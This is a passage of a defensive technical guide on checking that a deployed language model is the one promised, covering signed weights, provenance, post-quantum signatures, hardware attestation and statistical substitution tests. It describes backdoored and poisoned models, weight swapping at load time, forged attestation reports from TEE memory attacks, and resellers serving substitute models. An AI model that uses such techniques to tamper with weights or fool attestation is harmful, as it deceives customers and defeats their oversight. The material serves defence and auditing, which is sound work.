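A forged model signature could be even harder to discover. The State Department had a record of every mailbox access, but a thief with a publisher's bare key could sign an altered model on their own computer and deliver it to one firm without the publisher or any other customer seeing anything. With Sigstore, the customer's software rejects any signature missing from the public log, so the thief would have to leave an entry there. If publishers watch the log, this is a stronger reason to prefer Sigstore than the convenience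 Google emphasises.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature can reveal only changes made after signing, so the poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained would have passed every check in this procedure. Google therefore assumes, in its case for signing, that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. Checking signed weights for a backdoor requires other methods.

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA signs a model just before publishing it in the catalogue, after training, optimisation and packaging. A change at any of those earlier stages is therefore covered by a valid signature. NVIDIA illustrates its "Signed" badge with a Llama model that Meta trained. The badge shows that NVIDIA published these files. To check whether they match what Meta released, the firm would need Meta's digests or signature, and even those would not match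 the files if NVIDIA had converted them to another format.

The same problem arises when the firm's own engineers shrink the weights from 16 bits to 4 so that the model fits on cheaper machines. All 30 weight files change, and the publisher's signature no longer matches them. The firm should verify the original files, convert them on a controlled machine and sign the result with its own key.

A valid signature also doesn't show that the model is the latest version. An intruder who controls the download page could offer last year's release, with its genuine signature, because they know of an invoice that the older model processes incorrectly. The firm should record the version it expects along with the signer.

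Finally, the firm may verify one copy and run another. Under NVIDIA's instructions, the customer downloads and checks one copy of the model, but the software container that runs the model downloads its own. The container compares checksums on its download, which would catch a damaged file, but those checksums are only as trustworthy as the container they come with. The firm can largely fix this by having the server verify the files it is about to load, from storage that nobody can write to until they are loaded. An intruder with full control of the server could still change the weights once they are in memory, or skip the check and report success. Evidence about a running machine has to come from its hardware, and signatures on individual responses need separate keys; both belong with attestation.

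### Build provenance and bills of materials

Build provenance is a record of which system built a file, from which inputs and with which instructions. The best-known framework for it is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Its first build level requires only that the record exist. The second requires a hosted build service to generate and sign it. The third also requires the service to isolate each build and keep the signing key from the developers whose code it runs, so that they can't forge the record.

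Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, apply the SLSA approach to models, whose inputs are datasets, the training code, the machine-learning framework and sometimes an earlier model. They want publishers to sign the model during training and everyone who later handles it to verify the signature: the hub at upload, the customer before deployment, and any developer who trains a new model from it.

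Suppose the publisher's training service had recorded the digests of the 30 weight files a job produced and of the dataset it used. If an employee swapped one of the files before the release team signed the model, the new file's digest would not be in the training record, and a customer who checked the files against the record would notice. An ordinary signature would not reveal the swap. Provenance would not reveal malicious documents that were already in the dataset, but it would show which dataset to examine. Customers can't easily confirm the record by retraining the model, because training is expensive and two runs on large clusters seldom give identical weights.

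An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as its base model, datasets, software libraries and licences. It is most useful after something goes wrong. If researchers discover that a popular dataset contains malicious documents, a firm with these lists can search them for the dataset in minutes instead of writing to every supplier. Two widely used formats for software bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, also have fields for models and datasets.

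The list is still only the supplier's own account. A signature proves who made it, but the supplier can leave out a dataset by mistake or on purpose. OMS has an optional section for this kind of information, but in June 2025 Maruseac and colleagues described support for it as a future addition. They planned to work with the Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group, on fields for training data, model version and hardware.

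### Who signs

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, and it calls itself the first major model hub to do so. A customer can look for the badge on a model's page or list the signed versions from the command line. The stable version of the signing software came out in April 2025, with support from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer.

Progress is less clear at Kaggle and Hugging Face, the two hubs that Google names as popular open-source options. In April 2025, Maruseac and colleagues wrote that nothing on such hubs showed whether an uploaded model matched what its developer had intended. Google planned at the time to build signing into the model upload process, and Sigstore's developers had designed their software so that both hubs could adopt it. These plans don't show that either hub checks signatures today, so a customer should look for a signature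 file from the developer beside each model it wants to use.

Sigstore also suggests that a hub could sign unsigned models as they arrive. The hub's signature would protect a model from changes after the upload, but not from changes made before it reached the hub.

If a model's developer publishes no signature, the payments firm can still compare the files' digests with those from a second source, such as a cloud operator that distributes the same version, and then sign its own copy. If the digests match, tampering at either source is unlikely, but someone could have changed the model before the developer sent it to both.

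### The December 2026 warning about cryptography

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency told operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. NSA (2026) referred to recent discoveries by AI companies that affect some cryptography now in use.

RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, the two most common kinds, depend on nobody being able to calculate the secret key from the public one. A sufficiently large quantum computer could do that calculation, though none exists yet. Anyone who had one could sign an altered model as any publisher whose public key they had, without breaking into anything (the last row of the table above).

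The warning does not mean that anyone can forge these signatures today. In a joint statement that day, the White House's cyber office (ONCD) and two federal agencies, NSA and CISA, said the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) likewise reports that experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption. The NSA's guidance does tell operators to remove several unapproved methods, including some widely used to sign software. But *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that the guidance doesn't describe those methods as broken and allows larger versions of older ones, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap.

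The episode is awkward for signatures because one of the discoveries concerns a replacement standard. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that on 30 November Anthropic disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. One of them, ML-DSA, is for digital signatures. Anthropic said that the method does not break the standards in practice, but that the company is now "somewhat less confident" in the underlying mathematics over the long run, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

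Outside cryptographers who reviewed the result were calmer. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* relays interviews from Fortune in which Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell said the attack would need unrealistic computing resources. Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan said Anthropic had found no improved attack on the adopted standards themselves. It isn't clear that the agencies had this result in mind, since the NSA mentioned several companies and left its lattice-based standards, which include ML-DSA, unchanged.

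For the payments firm, quantum-resistant signatures are less urgent than quantum-resistant encryption. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, which could include invoices on their way to a provider. A signature doesn't conceal data, so collecting it now gives an adversary nothing to decrypt later. A forger with a future quantum computer could deceive only customers who still accepted the old kind of key, so the firm is safe from such forgeries if it stops accepting those keys in time.

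US national security systems have a closer deadline, as new purchases for them must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. A conference presentation by Stern (2026) lists the approved algorithms, which include ML-DSA-87 for signatures in general and LMS or XMSS for signing software and firmware. LMS and XMSS rely on digests rather than lattices, so Anthropic's result doesn't affect them. However, each key can make only a limited number of signatures, and reusing one of its single-use parts may allow forgeries. A publisher with a few dozen releases a year could work within these limits. The list also specifies SHA-384 or SHA-512 for digests, whereas descriptions of OMS usually give SHA-256 as the example, so a supplier to these systems should settle the digest method too.

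Other US federal agencies have more time, though accounts of their deadline differ. Otto reports that a June executive order moved the deadline for the whole transition from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin report that the final deadline is still 2035 and that the most important systems must have new signatures by 2031. None of these deadlines applies to a private firm that pays invoices in euros.

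Post-quantum signing of models is still at an early stage. OMS is not tied to one kind of key, but Maruseac and colleagues named no post-quantum algorithm when they introduced it. Encryption Consulting, a vendor, reports that a format combining a conventional and a post-quantum signature in one certificate was still a draft in 2026, and that using two separate signatures is the practical approach for now. Customers' software is usually the obstacle, because publishers can already sign with ML-DSA but customers need updated software to check the signature.

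OMS works well with two signatures because each can be a separate file next to the model. Older software would check only the first, and newer software would check both. Once the firm's software can read both signatures, it should require both to be valid. If one valid signature were enough, an attacker would need to break only the weaker method.

The firm can ask its publisher which signature method the publisher uses, when it will add a second one and how it will announce the new key. The firm should also keep the digests it has already recorded. Quantum computers threaten SHA-256 much less than RSA, so a digest recorded in 2026 should still let the firm detect a changed file after the accompanying signature can no longer be trusted.

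## Verifying a running model by hardware attestation

A customer that never receives a model's files can ask for attestation, a hardware-signed statement of what a machine has loaded. A firm that runs a downloaded model on its own servers can also use attestation. OPAQUE (2026), which sells software for this purpose, points out that having the weights does not prove that the approved model ran unmodified.

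The statement comes from a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose memory the machine's operator is not meant to read or alter. Intel's SGX isolates part of a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine (a computer simulated in software, with its own operating system), which suits a language model better. The processor encrypts the protected memory, so an intruder who takes over the provider's own operating system should not be able to read it.

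Computing on data that stays encrypted throughout would remove the need for special hardware, but it is far too slow. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for confidential model serving, cites one such system that generates about 0.2 tokens per second. At that rate, a model would take more than three minutes to write a proposed payment 40 tokens long.

### From start-up to the first prompt

Suppose the payments firm's provider offers attestation. Before the gateway sends an invoice, the following happens:

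1. The provider starts a protected virtual machine and switches its GPUs into protected mode. The GPUs turn off debugging functions that could expose their memory, and data travels between processor and GPU in encrypted form.
2. The hardware takes a digest of each piece of software as it loads. Engineers call these digests measurements. If the provider has arranged for it, software inside the virtual machine also measures the weights.
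3. The serving software creates a new pair of keys in protected memory. The private key never leaves.
4. The firm's gateway sends the machine a fresh random value.
5. The processor signs a report containing the measurements, the random value and the new public key. Each GPU signs a report of its own.
6. The gateway checks the signatures against the chip makers' certificates and compares the measurements with values it recorded beforehand.
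7. If everything matches, the gateway encrypts the invoice with the public key from the report and sends it.

Without the random value, an intruder could save a genuine report, replace the serving software and then pass the check with the old report. An intruder could also forward the firm's random value to an uncompromised machine and return that machine's report. That report would pass, but because of the public key, only the uncompromised machine could decrypt the invoice.

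*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes this way of encrypting prompts. It also describes a weaker arrangement in which the cloud operator decrypts the prompt before passing it to the protected machine. The operator can then read every invoice even though the attestation succeeds, so the firm should ask where decryption takes place.

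The GPU needs its own report because it does most of the computing and is physically separate from the processor. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company builds a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture. It also runs a service that checks the GPU's report and the processor's measurements against known good values. A firm that uses the service relies on NVIDIA's checks as well as its chips. On NVIDIA's HGX B200 and B300 systems, the protection extends to eight linked GPUs. If a model needs more than eight, the firm should ask how the provider protects the connections between machines, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave out of their design.

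### Where the expected values come from

A measurement is a string of characters, so the gateway needs the correct string in advance to compare it with. If the firm gets that string from the provider, a match shows that the provider is running the software it announced. Somebody still has to read the code to find out whether that software leaks invoices.

The reader also needs to know that the running program was built from that code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer that no single party control the build, because whoever does could add a function that the published code lacks. One remedy is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. The firm, or an auditor it trusts, can calculate the expected measurement without asking the provider. If a build isn't reproducible, specialists can compare the finished program with its source, or all parties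 can use a program that an outside organisation has built and checked.

Somebody has to read the software that attestation measures. In *Is private inference real yet?*, amiller reviewed several attested services in 2026 and graded one group of models "Stage 0". In May, those models were starting from development versions of the system software, and a start-up script let the operator log in remotely. The hardware had measured that script along with everything else, so attestation succeeded and was accurate, but the operator could still get in. No check on the customer's side could have removed that access.

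Some services do part of the checking for the customer. With Phala's *Private Inference*, the customer's software requests a report with a fresh random value, checks it locally and can compare it with a list of accepted versions. OpenGradient's *Private Inference* instead describes a public registry that validates each machine when it joins, and customers then look up the machine's keys there. This is simpler for customers, but they depend on the registry to check each machine properly and to remove it if someone finds a flaw in its software.

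### Why attestation often leaves out the weights

In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the program in the protected environment is a general-purpose loader. The developer, the cloud operator and the customer may all need to read its code to check that it leaks nothing, so it can't contain secret weights. The loader fetches and decrypts the weights after the hardware has measured it. Since the same loader can serve many models, its measurement is the same for all of them.

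An intruder could exploit this by leaving the loader alone and giving it different weights.

| What the intruder does | Report on the software only | Report that also covers the model and its settings |
|---|---|---|
| Alters the serving software | Changes | Changes |
| Replaces the weights | Stays the same | Changes |
| Rewrites a system prompt stored in a settings file | Stays the same | Changes |
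| Copies the weights | Stays the same | Stays the same |

An attacker could feasibly replace a model's weights as the model loads. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) describes an attack that does this, called Sleepy Pickles, which the security company's own researchers developed. The attacker would also have to get past the encryption of the stored weights, but an insider who prepares models for the loader may already be able to do so.

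### How a provider can commit to secret weights

A provider can let customers detect a change to the weights without showing them the weights. Suppose d is the digest of the model's manifest, the list of its files and their digests. The developer picks a secret random value r of 32 bytes and computes

c = SHA-256(r ‖ d),

where ‖ means that one value follows directly after the other. The result, c, is a commitment. The developer signs it and publishes it in a public log. When the loader starts, it receives r with the weights, recomputes c from the files it has actually loaded and includes the result in the data that the hardware signs. The gateway compares this value with the published one.

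If an intruder changes a single byte of the weights, d changes and so does c. The manifest should also cover the configuration, tokenizer and system prompt, since an intruder could otherwise alter those instead.

The random value r prevents anyone who doesn't know it from testing whether a file they hold is the served model. With a plain digest, a thief could confirm that a stolen copy was still in service, although nobody could reconstruct the weights from the digest. The developer can still give r and the weights to an auditor, who can confirm that the model they examined is the one used to compute c.

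The method depends on the loader. An altered loader could report the right value for the wrong weights, so customers must first check the software measurement. The loader must also reject requests to change the weights after it reports c. Computing the digests for a terabyte at one gigabyte a second takes about 17 minutes, which a provider can shorten by processing several files at once. The provider would need a new commitment for every new version, including one that only stores the weights in fewer bits.

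A simpler option is to build the developer's public key into the loader and have it accept only weights signed with the matching secret key. The software measurement would then show who had approved the weights but not which version was running, so someone with the signing key could still give this one firm an altered model. With a commitment in a public log, the altered model would need its own entry, which others could notice.

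### Releasing the weights only to an attested machine

Attestation can also protect a developer from the company that operates the machines. In the Amazon Bedrock arrangement, AWS receives the developer's model and runs it. A developer that didn't want to share the weights with a cloud operator could deliver them encrypted and keep the key on a separate key server.

The loader then sends the key server an attestation report that contains a temporary public key. The server checks the report, encrypts the weights' decryption key with that public key and returns it. The operator can relay these messages but can't use them. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* calls for attestation in both directions, so that the developer checks the machine before releasing the key and the customer checks it before sending a prompt.

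The location of the key server determines how much protection the developer gets:

- The cloud operator's own key service is the most convenient. However, somebody who takes over the developer's cloud account can edit the access rule and decrypt the weights without touching a protected machine, and so can an attacker who has compromised the operator.
- A server that the developer runs elsewhere avoids this problem, but the developer has to secure it and write software that checks attestation reports correctly.
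- A key server inside the protected environment never lets the key out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's levels SL4 and SL5 effectively require this option. It is also difficult to build, because some of these environments have no permanent storage.

The key server also has to stop accepting old versions of the loader. If someone finds a flaw in an old version that the server still accepts, an intruder can start that version, obtain the key and use the flaw to extract the weights.

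A thief who copies encrypted weights also needs the key to use them. A developer may keep encrypted weights in less secure storage, where an intruder can copy them slowly, and a cap on outgoing data would not delay theft of the key, which is only 256 bits long. A thief might also keep the encrypted copy for years, hoping to get the key or break the encryption later.

### Responses signed inside the protected environment

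An ordinary response signature uses a key that the provider manages. If a server at the edge of the provider's network signs every answer, the firm can tell that nobody has changed an answer since the server signed it. But an intruder who has replaced the model behind the server gets a valid signature on every false payment.

The signature shows more if the key exists only inside the protected environment. 0G (2026), which runs a network of independently owned machines for AI, generates a signing key there when a machine starts. The processor's and GPU's reports tie the public key to the environment, and the machine signs each answer before sending it. If the firm has checked the software measurement, a valid signature shows that the measured software produced the answer. An intruder who restarted the machine with different software would get a new key and a different measurement.

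The signature should cover the request as well as the answer. In OpenGradient's *Private Inference*, it covers a digest of the request, a digest of the answer and the time. If the signature covered only the answer, an intruder could take Monday's genuine proposal to pay 9,400 euros and return it on Tuesday in reply to another invoice. The firm should include a unique number in each request so that even identical invoices give different digests.

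0G says its signature proves that a response is authentic, and it does prove where the response came from. The model could still be wrong, though, and the signature identifies the weights only if the attestation report does. If someone altered the model but not the loader, the model would produce false payments that were still correctly signed.

When an answer arrives in pieces, the governance layer should wait for the whole answer and check its signature before allowing a tool call. OpenGradient's Python software does this. The firm should also store each request, answer and signature with the attestation report that covers the signing key. In a dispute, it could show what the provider's machine returned without relying on the provider's logs. In August 2026, OPAQUE and partners including AMD and Intel announced TRACE, a common format for this kind of evidence. It could spare a firm with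 several providers from writing a separate check for each.

### Real systems compared

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for a customer's phone or computer. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the device shares the key to a request only with machines whose measurements match a release in a public log. Willison (2024) notes that Apple promised to publish the software of every production version. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outsiders check the log, start a release on a Mac and run demonstration models.

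Those tools don't show which model is answering real requests. Apple says attestation covers all the code on a machine, but weights are data, so the attestation report may not identify them. In 2024, Trail of Bits relayed doubts about how much machine-learning code Apple would release. Apple designs the chips, signs the software and operates the service, so users who want to check its conduct still have to trust its hardware.

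Google's Private AI Compute has the same concentration of roles, because it runs on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that services of this kind can keep the weights encrypted outside the protected area, but this doesn't show whether Google does so. *OpenPcc* describes Google's assurances as difficult to verify. An outsider can therefore check less of Google's system than of Apple's.

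| System | What the attestation covers | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | All code on the machine | Every production release; demonstration models |
| Google's Private AI Compute | The protected environment on Google's chips | Too little for easy verification, according to *OpenPcc* |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design | The loader, whose measurement is the same for different models | The loader's source code, if its owners make it open |
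| 0G's Sealed Inference | The protected environment and its signing key | Attestation reports for each machine |
| OpenAI's Private Inference | Not disclosed | Nothing yet |

The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes a design that customers can't buy as a service. When Anthropic published the paper, it said it was "researching and building" the technology.

On 25 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a closed test of Private Inference, in which OpenAI processes a few companies' requests in a protected hardware environment. OpenAI has set no date for a wider launch. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a Chinese news report, adds that OpenAI has not disclosed how the service works, who is testing it or what it will cost. A company in the test should ask whether the attestation identifies the model, because the service can protect prompts from OpenAI's staff without doing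 so. It should also ask how the service handles updates and incidents. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's team for this kind of infrastructure, lists both among the difficulties of such systems.

Other developers offer something similar. Cohere's *Security Model* describes Model Vault Encrypted, which is meant to hide prompts and answers even from the company operating the machines. The document also lists the threats the design does not address, so buyers can compare these with their own list.

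Attested access to leading models appears to be on sale already. Phala's *Anthropic*, a catalogue page for Claude Opus 4.8, lists "Intel TDX" as the attestation and Phala as the provider. OpenGradient likewise offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through its private endpoint. In both cases the attested machine may be only a gateway that forwards requests to the usual service. Such a gateway can hide who sent a prompt, but the machine running the model still reads the prompt and could be running altered weights. The buyer should ask for the GPU's report and a measurement of the weights. If the seller can supply neither, the attestation gives no evidence about the model.

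A firm willing to use a downloadable model has more options. For example, it could rent a protected virtual machine with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs from Google Cloud, then load and measure weights it has already verified.

### The cost in speed

On current GPUs the slowdown can be small. NVIDIA reports that protected inference on its Blackwell chips reached up to 98% of normal performance, though "up to" makes this a best case. Frequent small tasks slow down more than large ones, because the protection adds a delay each time the processor sends work to the GPU. Tasks that move a lot of data to the GPU can also slow down.

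The slowdown matters more to a provider than to the payments firm. A provider with 1,000 busy GPUs would need about 20 more to make up for a 2% loss, and about 111 more for a 10% loss.

Checking a report is quick. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) reports that an extra check took 5.2 milliseconds, or 36% of the time for the ordinary one, which implies that the ordinary check took about 14 milliseconds. The ordinary check took about 120 milliseconds when a Microsoft service did it remotely. Neither figure includes the time to produce the report and send it to the customer. NVIDIA notes that a machine normally goes through attestation once, when it starts, so individual requests don't have to wait for it. With only 60 requests a day, the payments firm could ask for a fresh report each time.

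### The hardware attacks of autumn 2025

In autumn 2025, university researchers published three attacks on this hardware. All three require someone to attach a small device to the machine's memory.

| Attack | Hardware attacked | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Keys that sign attestation reports |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory |
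| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with the newer DDR5 memory | Attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines; signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |

The equipment is cheap. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the devices for WireTap and Battering RAM at 50 to 1,000 dollars. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built theirs for less than 1,000 dollars, although earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around 170,000 dollars. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, points out that TEE.fail also requires control of the machine's operating system. An outsider would find it hard to get both physical access and that control in a guarded data centre, but the data centre's operator already has them.

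A stolen attestation key lets an attacker sign false reports. Chuang and colleagues ran a language model application with no protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation, using a GPU report from a different computer. An attacker could do the same to the payments firm without entering its provider's building, by extracting a key from their own machine and forging a report with the expected measurements. An intruder in the provider's network could then direct the firm's requests to that machine. Every check on signatures and measurements would succeed, and the attacker could read the invoices.

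The same forgery threatens developers, because a key server that accepted the false report would release the key that decrypts the weights. TEE.fail also affects signed responses, because Chuang and colleagues took ordinary signing keys from the AMD virtual machine, and a serving program might use such keys to sign its responses.

Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks fall outside what their products are meant to withstand. Intel did not plan to register WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, but it pointed to an optional integrity mode on newer processors that adds protection against Battering RAM. Intel kept to the same position after *TEE.fail* (2025), a later attack that also works on those newer processors. The vendors' position is consistent, but it leaves a gap for customers who want attestation because they don't trust the operator.

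No software update fixes this weakness. SecurityWeek reports that Battering RAM's discoverers confirmed this for their attack, and Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them it could not change the memory encryption on current processors with an update. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

Customers can now sometimes check who holds the machine. Each processor has a unique number, which the chip maker's certificate ties to the key that signs its reports. The machine's owner can publish a signed list of the processors in its data centres. A report forged with a key from the attacker's own machine would carry the number of a processor that isn't on the list, and the gateway would reject it. Intel has such a scheme for its own processors. AMD gives cloud operators keys that identify the operator, and Sakurai's prototype supports processors from several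 makers. A developer's key server can use the same list to decide which machines may receive the weights.

The list doesn't help if the attacker can open one of the listed machines. RAND's recommendation of confidential computing at SL4 requires protection against physical attacks, so a provider needs guards, locked racks and rules that stop a technician from working unobserved, as well as these processors. Renting machines from a separate cloud operator can also help, because the provider's staff then have no physical access to them.

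### The payments agent's checks, in order

The gateway should make these checks for every machine that may handle an invoice. A large provider spreads requests over many machines, and a report from one shows nothing about the others.

| Check | What a failure looks like | A possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The machine supplies reports for its processor and GPUs | No report, or one for the processor only | The provider doesn't offer attestation for this model |
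| 2. The chip makers' certificates confirm the signatures | An unknown or revoked certificate | The gateway's certificates are out of date |
| 3. The report contains this request's random value | A different or missing value | A server on the way returned a stored report |
| 4. Debugging is off and the firmware is current | Debug mode, or an "out of date" status | A delayed update |
| 5. The processor is on the owner's signed list | An unlisted number | New machines that the owner hasn't added |
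| 6. The software measurement is one the firm accepts | An unfamiliar value | An update that the provider didn't announce |
| 7. The commitment to the weights matches the published one | A different value, or none | A new model version |
| 8. The signature on the answer is valid and covers this request | An invalid signature | The machine restarted and created a new key |

Most providers of leading models will fail check 1 today, and the firm then has to decide whether to accept the provider's word. If the provider does offer attestation, the gateway should block the request before the invoice leaves the firm if any of the first seven checks fails. The gateway must not switch to an ordinary connection to keep payments moving, because an intruder could bypass attestation by making it fail. The firm can test this by changing one character of the expected software measurement and confirming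 that the gateway blocks the next request.

An unfamiliar measurement at check 6 or 7 usually results from an update. The firm should confirm the update through a known contact at the provider and add the new value only after somebody has reviewed the change. It should also remove the old value, so that an intruder can't bring back a version with a known flaw.

A failure at check 8 is different because the firm has already sent the invoice to the machine. The firm should discard the proposed payment, keep the answer as evidence and request a new report before it tries again. If the signature fails a second time on a machine that passes the other seven checks, somebody may be altering answers on their way back, and the firm should pay invoices by hand until the provider can explain the failure.

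## Testing a model whose identity or history is unproved

Few providers of leading models offer attestation that covers the weights, so most customers can judge which model they are getting only from its answers. A customer that has the weights can also search them for a backdoor. A model that passes identity tests may still have a backdoor, because a well-made one leaves ordinary answers unchanged.

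Three methods can help to show whether the served model is the one promised.

| Method | What the provider must supply | What the customer needs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | The text of many answers | Answers from a trusted copy of the model |
| Comparison of token probabilities | Text, and usually the probability of each token | The model's weights |
| Re-running requests | Text, sampling settings and the random numbers used | The model's weights and matching software |

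The payments firm buys a closed model and the developer keeps the weights, so the firm can run only the two-sample test itself. An auditor working with the developer could run all three tests.

### Comparing two samples of answers

A model picks its tokens partly at random, so a single odd answer shows little. A two-sample test compares many answers from the service with many from a trusted copy of the model, to see whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

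In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, position by position, and counted the tokens that matched. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy share 20 tokens on average, two answers from the service also share 20, but one answer from each shares only 15. The test value is 20 + 20 − 2 × 15 = 10. For identical models it would be close to zero. To judge whether 10 is large, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the value each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 10 or more, the auditor concludes that the models differ. With that threshold, a service running the same model as the trusted copy still fails about one test in 20.

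Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, an average of 10 answers to each and at most 50 tokens per answer. With these settings, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting an altered version of the model, such as one with its weights stored in fewer bits. It always detected a swap for a different model, except between some members of Meta's Llama family, where the chance was about 75%. The test also detected light further training on 1,000 examples more than half the time.

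In summer 2024, 11 of 31 Llama services from nine providers failed the test, which cost less than a dollar per service. One or two failures would have been normal if all 31 had been faithful to Meta's weights. Some services' outputs differed more from those of Meta's weights than a different model's would have. A provider that failed may have compressed the weights or made a software error, so a failure doesn't show bad faith.

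*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, April 2025) found the same test less effective. For smaller models, it had less than a 20% chance of detecting a compressed version even when that version produced every answer. For larger models, it did no better than chance when the compressed version produced only 20% of the answers. An auditor should measure how well such a test works on the model in question before relying on it.

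### Five short questions

A newer test, described in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), needs much shorter answers. It asks a model to choose from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Each model picks some options more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. The test asks each of five questions 50 times and compares the choices with 1,000 stored answers from a trusted source.

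Suppose one question offers the letters A, B and C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted copy, 1,000 answers | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| Service, 50 answers | 20 | 15 | 15 |

If the same model produced both rows, the service's 50 answers should include about 29.5 As, 15 Bs and 5.5 Cs, based on the combined totals. For each of the six counts, the auditor squares the difference between the actual and expected numbers and divides by the expected number, then adds the results to get 20.6. With three options, a sum at least this large arises by chance with probability e^(−20.6/2), or about 1 in 30,000.

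The test then combines the results for the five questions, giving most weight to the strongest evidence. If one question has a probability of 0.0001, the lowest the method allows, and the other four have 0.5, the combined figure is about 0.0005. A plain average would be 0.4, which would hide the one strong result.

Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 models with another. They looked more closely at four of the models and found that the test was right more than 99.5% of the time when it used 250 requests. With 50 requests, it was right 97.8% of the time for a DeepSeek model and 91.5% for GLM-5.3. These percentages mostly measure how well the test catches substitutes, because each model was tested against 15 substitutes and only one honest service. A test that caught every substitute but wrongly failed the honest service 5% of the time would still score 99.7%.

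An audit of 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents, so a firm can afford to test often, but frequent testing will produce false alarms. At a 5% threshold, a firm that tests on each of 250 working days should expect 12 or 13 a year. It could repeat each failed audit with new requests and contact the provider only if the second audit also fails.

A change in settings can also cause a failure, even when the same model is still answering. Miao and colleagues found that for some models a minor change was enough. Such a failure may still be useful to a customer worried about compromise, because a secretly rewritten system prompt is one of the things the customer wants to discover.

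### Finding a trusted copy to compare with

A customer who buys through a reseller can get its reference answers from the developer's own service. The payments firm already buys directly from the developer, so if an intruder has altered the model there, any new reference answers will come from the altered model.

The firm has two partial solutions. It can store a set of answers now and compare later answers with them, although it will need a new set after every announced update. It can also compare answers from two routes to the same model, such as the developer's own service and a cloud operator's. A difference would need an explanation, but agreement would not rule out a change made to the weights before the developer delivered them to the cloud operator.

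### Resellers that serve other models

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined resellers that offer well-known models without documenting where they send requests. They identified 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and audited three of them. All three offered the same eight models, which made 24 service-model combinations to test.

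Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. In 11 of the 24 cases, that was not the model the reseller had promised. Two resellers answered requests for OpenAI's GPT-5 with text that most resembled the output of GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download.

Zhang and colleagues built six services to test how often the tools make mistakes. Three served the advertised model and three served a substitute.

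| Tool | Honest services wrongly failed | Substitutes missed |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 3.00% | 5.00% |
| Two-sample test of Gao and colleagues | 4.67% | 18.67% |

With a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 honest services would produce fewer than one failure on average, so false alarms are unlikely to explain all 11 failures. However, the error rates come from only three pairs of models. A match with another model also supports a claim of substitution but doesn't prove it.

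A model can pass an identity test and still perform worse than it does through the official service. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, yet the model got only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions right there, compared with 83.82% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. Customers should therefore test how well the model does the work they need, as well as its identity.

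Good benchmark results do not prove which model is being served. One reseller appeared to serve Qwen2.5-7B in place of GPT-4o-mini. Testing only graduate-level science questions would not have revealed the substitution, because the two models scored almost the same on them, 42.93% and 44.61%. On competition mathematics they scored 3.33% and 14.44%.

### Comparing token probabilities

An auditor who has the model's weights can learn more from each answer by running it through a trusted copy and comparing the probability the copy gives each token with the probability the provider reported. If the provider reports 0.90 and the copy calculates 0.91, the difference is probably harmless, but repeated gaps such as 0.90 against 0.72 suggest different weights. This method needs fewer answers than a two-sample test because comparing probabilities directly avoids most of the randomness in how tokens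 are chosen.

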